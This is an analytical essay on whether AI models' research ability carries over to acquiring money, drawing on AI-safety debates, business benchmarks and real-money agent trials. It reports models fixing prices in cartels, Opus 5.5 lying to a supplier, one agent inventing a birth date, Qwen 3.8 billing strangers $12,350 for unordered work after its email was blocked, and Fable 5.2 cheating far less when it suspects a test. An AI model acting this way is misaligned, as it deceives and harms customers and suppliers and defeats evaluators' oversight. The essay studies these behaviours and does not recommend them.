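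Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 discussion, argued in November 2023 that being good at long tasks and "wanting" things are more or less the same thing. Soares used "wanting" only to describe behaviour. If a blender spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might say it wanted to blend apples, whatever was happening inside it. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and only something that keeps returning to its target will finish them. Soares added that the target need not be the one the developers intended.

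Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that this treated two kinds of wanting as one. A language model asked to achieve X will suggest ways around obstacles to X, and will do the same for Y if asked for Y. Arguments about dangerous AI also require a system whose aims people can't choose or test. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things in the dangerous sense, but because of training that rewards success in many different situations, rather than skill at long tasks in particular.

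Another participant described how an AI could learn to do science without learning to gain power. If an AI works on a six-month project and a person rates each hour's work by how much it seems to help, the AI might learn to care only about the next rating. The project could still get finished, even though the AI doesn't aim to finish it. The participant acknowledged that this may greatly reduce performance, because a reviewer can't always tell which hours will matter.

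Christiano's reply is a good answer about disposition, but it concedes a lot about ability. If a system can find a route to X or Y on request, it can find a route to money when someone asks for money. When Ngo proposed an AI that only writes plans for imaginary situations, Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty, pointing out that someone could describe the real situation to it and get a real plan. So an AI with no wants of its own might never try to acquire anything, but it could still be very useful to a person who did, unless it lacked the necessary knowledge.

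### The case for a separate skill

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity. At least three of these are ways of gaining allies, access or money. If the six are separate abilities, a system could be good at technology research without having the others.

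But Bostrom sorted tasks by what they achieve, which doesn't show whether a mind uses different mechanisms to do them. A list of school subjects would separate cooking from chemistry, although both involve measuring and heating things. Bostrom also argued that a system able to improve its own intelligence could use that ability to gain any of the others it lacked. His list is therefore better evidence that an AI can gain some abilities before others than that it can keep lacking the rest. The list is least reassuring about an AI that does AI research, because its job is to improve AI.

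Routes to the same resource can be quite different. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* suggested that a special-purpose program might build a billion-dollar company just by playing the stock market very well. But the commenter thought only a dangerous system could build one by selling a real product in a crowded industry, because outwitting competitors is not far from outwitting people in general. Some kinds of resource acquisition may therefore need less general ability than good science does.

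Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence may add little to long-range strategy because the world is so noisy. Whether they are right depends on the source of the noise. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 12% of the time. If the failures are mistakes that a better planner would avoid, raising each step to 99% raises the whole plan to 82%, so intelligence helps more in a long plan than in a short one. If the failures are pure chance, such as a fire at a supplier's warehouse, even a perfect planner would succeed only 12% of the time.

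That calculation assumes that one failure ruins everything. If each step takes a day and the planner can retry failed steps, the scheme will almost certainly succeed, and will take 22 days on average instead of 20. Soares argued similarly, in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan everything in advance, so a good reasoner acts, looks at what happened, and thinks again. Noise does the most damage where a single failure is final, as with a bankruptcy or an arrest. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore much stronger against a secret plan to seize a country than against an attempt to rent some computers. It also applies to a thirty-year research programme, so its force depends more on a project's length than on whether the project's aim is power or science.

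A third version of the case concerns how easily success can be checked. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. This would explain why a model can find proofs that eluded people and still be unable to sell anything. A proof checker can judge thousands of attempts in a day, both while the model is being trained and while it works. Profit is also easy to check, but it may take months to arrive, and it doesn't show which decision was responsible.

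The chasm doesn't divide science from business, though, because the evidence Kapoor and colleagues give for it includes the two rejected scientific papers. During that experiment, AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents what was wrong with their work, often raising the same problems the human experts raised later. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same unpromising approach. A shop owner whose product isn't selling can make the same mistake by rewriting the advertisement instead of changing the product.

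Knowing when to start again may thus be a skill that open-ended research and business both need, and that the agents in the experiment lacked. If so, developers have good reason to train models in it for research, and may unintentionally make them better at business too. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is true, training for research would close the present gap between models' ability at proofs and at sales, which would worry anyone who hopes the gap will last.

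### What else it takes to acquire resources

The agent with the 30-day job had a file that described getting machines as a single action. Suppose it actually has to get two machines, and plans to pay the rent on them by selling a small program to accountants. Besides planning, it will need knowledge of the local market, people's trust, some legal standing, a little starting money, and some luck. It will also have rivals, and it will learn slowly whether its decisions were good.

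A better planner could obtain much of the local knowledge. It could read what accountants complain about online, ask a few of them what they use now, and offer a trial version at two prices. This is active science on a small scale. Some facts will remain out of reach, such as the discount a rival privately gives its largest customer. But a system that can decide which question to ask next will soon learn much of the rest once it can ask questions or run experiments, so withholding commercial facts from it works only until then.

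The agent could often plan around a lack of starting capital too, most obviously by doing paid work first. If it is a first-rate engineer, it can earn money from its research ability with very little commercial skill, as long as somebody is willing to hire it and has a way to pay it.

Planning helps less with trust. An agent can decide to do small jobs well and collect references, but it can't win a client's confidence in a week if the client wants to see a year of reliable work. Legal identity is harder still, because banks open accounts for people and companies, and an AI system is neither. In the Andon Labs trial, the harness supplied the account. Without a supplied account, the agent's best plan would probably be to find a person who will sign the papers, and it would then depend on that person's goodwill.

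Rivals respond to what the agent does, while a theorem stays the same no matter how many people try to prove it. Anticipating a rival's reply is a form of planning, as chess programs show, but the benefit depends on how much better the agent plans than its rivals. If a new seller of software for accountants and an established one both use the same AI model to set prices, a better model may not help either against the other. Alex Turner, who wrote the power-seeking theorems with several colleagues, suggested in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that an AI might solve a hard technical problem while still too weak to win its users much power, because opponents make power hard to gain. Turner also said that he believed this less after writing it down.

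However well the agent plans, it has to wait for feedback from the real world. Suppose 2% of visitors to its website buy the program, and it wants to know whether a new page would raise this to 3%. By the usual statistical standards, it would have to show each version to about 3,800 people. With 100 visitors a day, the test would take 76 days, far longer than the 30-day job. A better planner would look for a bolder change. If it found one that might raise the rate to 6%, it would need only about 370 people per version, and the test would take just over a week. That is still slower than checking a proof, which the agent could do in an afternoon.

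Luck is by definition outside a planner's control, but a planner can arrange to depend on it less. If one product launch in ten succeeds however well the seller prepares, an agent that can afford only one launch has a 10% chance of success. An agent that can afford ten has a 65% chance that at least one will work. The second agent started with more money but may be no better at planning.

Several of these ingredients are circumstances, not skills. A gifted trader in prison has no bank account or customers, but that doesn't make her bad at trading. Similarly, if an AI fails to acquire resources when it lacks these ingredients, we learn little about whether it uses separate mental machinery for business. But a better planner won't automatically become richer, because banks can decide whose accounts to open and employers can decide which AI systems may spend their money.

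## Do AI models get better at simulated business as they get better at everything else?

In a simulated business, every AI model gets the same bank account, storeroom and customers, so no model fails because a bank refused it an account. Any difference in profit comes from the models, their harnesses or luck. This makes simulations convenient for checking the correlation claim. If it is true, scores in simulated business should rise along with scores in mathematics, coding and science.

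### Why benchmark scores rise together

Scores in those other subjects do rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. For each pair of benchmarks it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

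Part of this agreement comes from ranking old models alongside new ones. Suppose developers release two models a year for five years. In each year's pair, the model better at mathematics is worse at trading, but both models beat all earlier ones at both skills. The rank correlation between mathematics and trading is 0.94 over all ten models, although it is −1 within any single year. Epoch AI gives a similar warning. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Comparisons between models released within a few months of each other are more informative, but there are fewer of them.

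Principal component analysis is another way to study how scores move together. If a school gives each pupil marks in mathematics, physics, French and history, the analysis multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights (with their overall size fixed) that make the pupils' totals differ as much as possible. This total is the first component. If pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, every weight will be positive and the first component will resemble an overall grade. The second component is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. It might give the sciences positive weights and the other subjects negative ones, which would separate pupils stronger in the sciences from those stronger in French and history.

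In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variation in models' scores, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. That share may be a little too high, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which tends to make benchmarks look more alike. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score higher on it if they are good at using computers to get things done, and lower if they are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

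Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for each improvement. AI history has examples of both. Training early language models on ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks, whereas AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

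Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but the difference matters to anyone who wants a model that is strong at research and weak at commerce. In a deep world, training a model on science would also improve its trading. In a contingent world, a developer could leave out commercial training and expect the model to stay weak at commerce. Epoch AI thinks the Claude models' profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make those models exceptional at advanced mathematics. As a better test, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether scores still follow the general component. A benchmark in which models run a vending machine is a reasonable candidate.

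### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates prices by email, and orders goods, which arrive at a storeroom. It then stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers are dishonest, and the honest ones also bargain hard. Deliveries run late, a trusted wholesaler may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A model that fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Otherwise, its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs.

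These rules come close to a fair test of ability, since the model has the tools, permission and instructions to make as much money as it can. If it did nothing, the daily fee would use up its $500 by day 250, whereas doing nothing may have been the best policy in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial with real shops.

Petersson (2025) presents *Vending-Bench*, an earlier version of the benchmark, partly as a test of models' ability to acquire capital, "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". The best models of the time made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it began to fail, often after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and it rarely recovered.

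Models have improved a great deal since then. In late November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the second version of the benchmark with $5,478, according to an online summary, *Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.5 had $4,967, Sonnet 4.5 had $3,839 and Grok 4 had $1,999. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy goods cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

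Even so, there is a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. That estimate can be reasonable even if nobody has earned that much, but it is less solid than a score. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and finds that the record grows by $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to get from Astra's balance to $63,000. But each record is higher than the last, so the line would slope upwards even if new models didn't usually do better than old ones. To find out whether they do, we have to look at the models that set no record.

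GPT-6.2 Astra, a close relative of the model in first place, beats all human-designed software at scheduling and packing problems. Choosing what to stock and when to reorder is a similar problem once the costs and demand are known. If a planner that strong earns a quarter of what a good strategy could, it probably struggles to find out the costs and demand, to bargain, or to keep track of the business for a year.

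### Three models that fell behind

Opus 4.8 earned much less on Vending-Bench than the older Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes typical of far weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes.

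Some of this may be a memory problem. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, far more than a model can take into account at once, so the harness periodically replaces older material with a shorter version. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which more than doubled the number of these replacements. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that it remembered things for longer because it filled its memory less often. If so, thinking harder about each decision made the model worse at running the business for a year. But memory doesn't explain every collapse. In the original benchmark, Petersson found no clear link between when a model's memory filled up and when its run went wrong.

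Opus 4.8 also behaved better than its predecessors. Andon Labs found that it still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, and found none of the other deception it had seen in recent Claude models. This greater honesty probably didn't cost Opus 4.8 money, since an honest trader can still keep a machine full and decline to wire $9,000 to a stranger. Other models' results also support this view. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more than any model before it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Anthropic's Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier misconduct, yet Fable 5 earned only about $5,700.

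The second disappointing result may be bad luck. Opus 5 averaged $11,182, and its successor Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The $1,947 difference is smaller than the margin listed on the leaderboard for Opus 5's average alone, which is $2,094 either way.

If the decline is real, scruples are again a poor explanation. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models, and Opus 5.5 refused to join them, but a model running alone has nobody to form a cartel with. Opus 5.5 was also willing to deceive suppliers. In one solo run, it lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new wholesaler that its previous distributor had charged roughly those lower prices.

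Fable 5.2 is the most striking of the three. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that it leads a general index of AI ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. But it came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had by then taken first place with $16,484.

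The same outlet relays Andon Labs' account of what went wrong. Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that each product has its own base sales and price sensitivity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had memory problems. Andon Labs attributed only part of the low score to the model's reluctance to take risks.

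Suspecting a test does change how Fable 5.2 behaves in other settings. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task that tempts it to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's own audits also suggest that suspicion affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for the closely related Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated review linked the model's sense of being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that these scores don't show whether the suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

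On Vending-Bench 2, it is unclear even whether suspicion of being tested raises or lowers a model's earnings. A model that believes its suppliers are traps will order in small quantities, which is sensible when some of them really are dishonest. A model that believes nobody can get hurt might take bigger risks. Fable 5.1 earned $5,422 and reacted much less to being told about a test than Fable 5.2, which made 78% more money. Suspicion may have held Fable 5.2 back, but if so, other improvements must have outweighed the loss.

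Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, acknowledged in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that if a model knows it is in a simulation, evaluators can't tell whether it would treat real customers the same way or is acting that way only because it thinks no one will suffer. The problem is worse for a well-known benchmark because each new model may have read about it, so Vending-Bench 2 is no longer quite the unfamiliar test that Epoch AI wanted.

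### Running a company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a larger business to manage. Each model ran NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company, for 500 simulated days. The company began with $1 million and no customers. The score was the company's cash at the end, and the run ended early if the balance fell below zero.

A model runs NovaMind by writing programs. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, improving the product and negotiating with large customers, and it can search a company database of 19 tables. The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, some of which stay hidden until the model pays for market research. Each customer subscribes only if the product is good enough for the price. The model can't see customers' standards or how satisfied they are, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations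 and complaints. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations, and money spent on the product may take weeks to bring in any revenue.

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and only three models finished any run with more than they started with. Fable 5 reached $12.63 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.31 million and Opus 4.8 reached $2.40 million. These best runs overstate how well the models usually did, since GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 went bankrupt once each. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three of its runs but never finished with more than $365,346.

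The winners followed different strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers fastest, then let the number dwindle to zero by day 420. That would be strange for a real company, but less so when only the final cash counts. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the last week and continued to revise its plans.

The researchers compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three weaker models to see what separated good runs from bad ones. The two stronger models spent more of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each group, and their early forecasts of cash four weeks ahead were much more accurate. They also used the word "if" more often in their notes, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of planning for different outcomes. Scientists also look for hidden patterns in noisy data and make forecasts from them, so these findings fit the identity claim. But NovaMind runs on code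 and database queries, which gives good programmers an advantage they would not have in many businesses.

### The program that beat every model

None of the models did as well as a simple program that uses no AI model and finished with $15.76 million. The program keeps its prices fixed and sells to one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000, and it adjusts the company's computing capacity to match recent use. It never does market research or negotiates.

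The program had two large advantages. Chen and colleagues picked it from 24 versions after running each for the full 500 days, with the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) that they used for the models. The program also advertised on the best channel for its customers, which it took from a table inside the simulator, while the models had to work out the best channel from their own sales.

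The comparison is unfair to the models as a contest, but it still helps separate planning from knowledge, because the program does no searching while it runs. A handful of fixed rules, based on the right facts, beat every model that had to discover those facts while its mistakes counted against it. This suggests that the models' main weakness was how little they knew about this particular market. It also shows the value of rehearsal, since the researchers could replay the same 500 days until they found a good policy, which a real shop owner can't do.

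Chen and colleagues also estimate, very loosely, that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, far more than the program did. They assume that the company wins and keeps customers from all 26 groups, and they apply a discount of about half for delays and other friction. Nobody has demonstrated a strategy that gets close to that figure.

### Would a shorter run be easier?

Chen and colleagues cut the run to 50 days and told the models to maximise their cash over that period. No model finished with more than $1 million. The researchers conclude that most models are still weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. If they are right, something other than a long horizon makes business hard for these models.

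However, 50 days may be too short for anyone to recover an investment. In its best 500-day run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 and later reached $12.6 million. The rule-based program spends about $330,000 on development and advertising in its first 50 days. The best policy for a 50-day run may be to spend almost nothing and finish slightly below $1 million. A model that did this would fail by the researchers' standard despite having planned perfectly, while a model that invested heavily, as if it still had 500 days, would have made a planning mistake. So the size of each model's loss matters more than the fact that it lost money.

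Researchers could settle the question by running many versions of the rule-based program for 50 days. If one made a profit without using hidden information, the models would be missing something besides long-term planning ability.

Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Sonnet 4.6, the model tested. In the full simulation, competitors partly copy the company's improvements, so some of the difficulty comes from their response to its success.

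In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the harness, moving Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Both models then took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' instructions, which focus on software engineering, were responsible. Because the models themselves were the same, a low business score in one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

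The choice of harness may also help explain why Opus 4.8 earned far less than Opus 4.7 from the vending machine but did far better at NovaMind, where Opus 4.7's best run ended with $70,620. The CEO-Bench harness clears every model's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only a file of notes, so long reasoning may have done less damage to Opus 4.8's memory. NovaMind also has no wholesalers who might cheat it. Under either explanation, Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have become worse at business in general.

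### Do the two simulations agree?

Five models have scores from both simulations, which is enough to show how a rank correlation works but too few to trust the result. The last column of the table is the squared difference between each model's two ranks.

| Model | CEO-Bench, best run | Rank | Vending-Bench 2, average | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 | about $5,700 | 5 | 16 |
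| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 | $9,619 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 3 | $10,937 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | $54,327 | 4 | $8,314 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 5 | $7,524 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22. With n models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 22}{5\times 24} = -0.10$$

Opus 4.8 could be added as a sixth model. Its exact earnings are missing from the table, but it finished outside the top ten on Vending-Bench 2, where the tenth-place model earned $7,343. Including it lowers the correlation to −0.20 if it earned less than Fable 5, or to −0.31 if it earned more.

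If running a business were a single skill, we would expect a correlation closer to the 0.79 that Epoch AI found for benchmarks of the same kind. But Fable 5 accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation among the other four models in the table is 0.80. The order of the bottom three at NovaMind also means little, since all of them lost more than 90% of their money.

Fable 5 did better than any other model at NovaMind but earned about half as much as Opus 4.7 from the vending machine. The reasoning settings and harnesses differed, which may explain the mixed results. Fable 5 may also be better at running a business through code and forecasts than at haggling by email. If so, even making money involves more than one skill, and a developer who sees a model fail at one kind of business can't assume it will fail at another.

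Epoch AI finds that general capability correlates strongly with release date, so release order is a rough proxy for general ability. On Vending-Bench 2, earnings for xAI's models rose from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $3,887 for Grok 4.5, $9,047 for Grok 4.6 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. OpenAI's rose from $7,524 for GPT-5.5 to $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. The relationship is weaker for Anthropic's six Opus models from 4.5 to 5.5, where the rank correlation between release order and earnings is 0.43 if Opus 4.8 earned the least, or 0.60 if Opus 4.5 did.

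These figures support the correlation claim as a long-run trend, but they also show that it predicts the next release poorly. The differences between developers fit a contingent world somewhat better than a deep one, since a single underlying ability should raise business scores whoever trains the model. But those differences are the reverse of what Epoch AI's second component suggested, because it showed older Claude models doing relatively well at practical computer tasks, and running a vending machine is one of those. A developer's strengths can evidently change within a year or two, so a gap between a model's research and business abilities may not persist in the next generation.

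### Large models and idle ones

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on persuading people to provide money, the part of business that is resource acquisition in the plainest sense. In its simulation, EnterpriseArena, a model manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months, starting with $15 million. Each month it can look things up and then take one action. It can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, request new funds, or do nothing. Requests often fail, and successful ones take one to six months to pay out. Conditions turn bad between about month 40 and month 60, so a good manager raises money well before then. Running out of cash ends the run with a score of zero.

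Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived all 132 months, though the survival rates they give for their 11 models average 19%. Two experienced finance professionals also took the test. Both survived, and they raised $207 million on average, more than twice as much as the best model.

That model was one of the smallest. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and survived 80% of its runs, while a version with 397 billion survived 20%. Han and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably do better, and their sample supports this. But each model had only about five runs, so the smaller Qwen model survived four times and the larger one once. If the two were equally good, five survivals in ten runs would be split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Size is also a rough measure of general ability here, because some of the 11 models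 date from 2024 and others from 2026.

GPT-5.4's failure is harder to attribute to chance, because it went bankrupt in every run. OpenAI had introduced it as its most capable model for professional work. It looked into the company's affairs at the start, then did nothing in 99.1% of months until the cash ran out. The larger Qwen model was more active but also failed. It repeatedly made forecasts, never closed the books, and delayed raising money until it was nearly too late. The finance professionals looked things up much less often than either model, but they closed the books in 94% of months, so they knew the company's financial position.

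GPT-5.4 may not have known how to raise money, or it may have stopped paying attention. The theorem benchmark resolved a similar doubt about Astra by preventing it from stopping early, and researchers could test GPT-5.4 in a similar way by asking it every month whether the company needs funds. If a reminder were enough to keep the company in business, GPT-5.4's inactivity would be little protection against someone who wanted it to raise money.

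## What happens when AI agents try to earn real money?

An agent that opens a real business has to find its own customers, which a simulation would provide. In Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, which began on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra sold nothing.

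According to Faisal, each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models could also start further agents to share the work. The rules barred cold outreach (contacting strangers who haven't asked to hear from you). Businesses had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

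The table combines Andon Labs' results for each business with the revenue Faisal reports. Spending is revenue plus losses and excludes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95, $503 |
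| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Andon Labs ranks the models by profit, so Astra came first. An owner who left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) relays Andon Labs' comment that Astra's preference for doing nothing came more from pessimism than from data. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, too little to learn much about demand. Fable made one sale for every $156 it spent, and at that rate Astra's $447 would have produced about three sales. Astra's total of zero is therefore not far below what such a small budget could be expected to produce, especially as it turned some customers away. A small budget doesn't explain Neon's result, because Neon made one sale and would have made nine at Fable's rate.

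Fable found paying customers but spent too much to reach them. One business sold reports for energy-code permits to four builders at an average of $79 each, but spent about $112 per order. Another sold same-day funeral programmes to two customers for $338 in total, but spent $841. The other five sales brought in $44 in total.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, which implies about 650 clicks, and that the typical rate for sites run by people is 4%. At that rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, almost enough to cover Fable's spending. The gap is too large to be explained by luck. It may reflect weak products or poorly targeted ads, but also the lack of reviews for a three-day-old shop, which would hurt a human owner too.

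Some of the agents' apparent caution came from their lack of legal standing. Sign-up forms ask for a date of birth, which an AI doesn't have. Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help, although the trial was supposed to run without any. Neon completed tasks that the other two sent to a person. So an honest agent may have to wait for human help with a form that a dishonest one would fill in itself, and better planning would do little to change that.

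### Seven agents with fewer rules

The ban on cold outreach could have reduced the models' sales, since many small businesses find their first customers by writing to strangers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial without that ban. Each of the seven models had 72 hours, $300 in a bank account, a payments account, an email address and full control of a computer. Their browsing tools could get past the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

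The agents earned nothing except $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent $360 of their $2,100, and running the models cost about $2,800.

The agents' paid advertisements appeared only 76 times, and their sites had only 11 genuine visitors. Even a shop that sells to 4% of its visitors has a 64% chance of selling nothing to the first 11. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether the agents could have persuaded visitors to buy, but better evidence that they were bad at attracting them.

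The agents relied mainly on email, sending 2,797 messages. Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a thread where programmers advertise that they are looking for work, then offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of hearing from it about three times a day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that audits computer code and sent free reports to the code's owners. When email providers blocked its messages, it started sending invoices instead, because the payments company Stripe emails those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action".

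The invoices showed quite resourceful planning. When one channel was blocked, Qwen found another that reached the same people. But it failed to predict how strangers would react to a bill, or perhaps gave their reaction no weight. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped the run, which was plainly right, so the $0 result doesn't show how much Qwen could have taken. If a single recipient had paid the cheapest invoice, for $49, Qwen would have finished with more revenue than all the other agents. An agent's profit from honest trade may therefore be a poor guide to how much money it could get dishonestly.

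Most of the agents also chose to sleep for the majority of the time, so they worked for less than the full 72 hours. Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting makes sense for a business that has written to customers and needs their replies, but it makes much less sense for one that has no customers and hasn't tried another way to find them.

In an earlier trial by the same company, the agent didn't have to invent a product. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and a budget of $350. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The company praised the model's engineering and said it made several legitimate changes to the code, but Sol spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Of its 1,129 actions with tools, 908 were typed computer commands, which suggests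 that it used mostly a programmer's methods on a marketing problem.

Bottleneck Labs gains attention from startling results, and it recruits staff and subscribers on the site that reports them. But it has published full records of the seven runs, so anyone can check its account. Andon Labs' main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, and the company has begun offering outsiders the platform on which its agents run businesses. It would benefit if people thought agents were nearly ready to run businesses, so its reports of losses are more credible than its optimism.

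### Businesses that last for months

Andon Labs bases its optimism largely on vending machines. According to IntuitionLabs, Andon Labs and Anthropic launched Project Vend in mid-2025, with Claude running a small vending shop in a San Francisco office. By August, agents ran seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took requests through Slack. People restocked the machines for a fee.

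Early on, the agents were easy to exploit. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. That agent had customers, legal standing and permission to charge, but it either couldn't tell a reasonable request from a trick or couldn't say no. The agents have since improved. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Both the models and their tools changed over that period, so it's unclear whether better planning caused the improvement.

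An office machine also has an unusually easy market. Unlike a café or a shop, it doesn't have to attract strangers, because the same people walk past it every day and can tell the agent what they want to buy.

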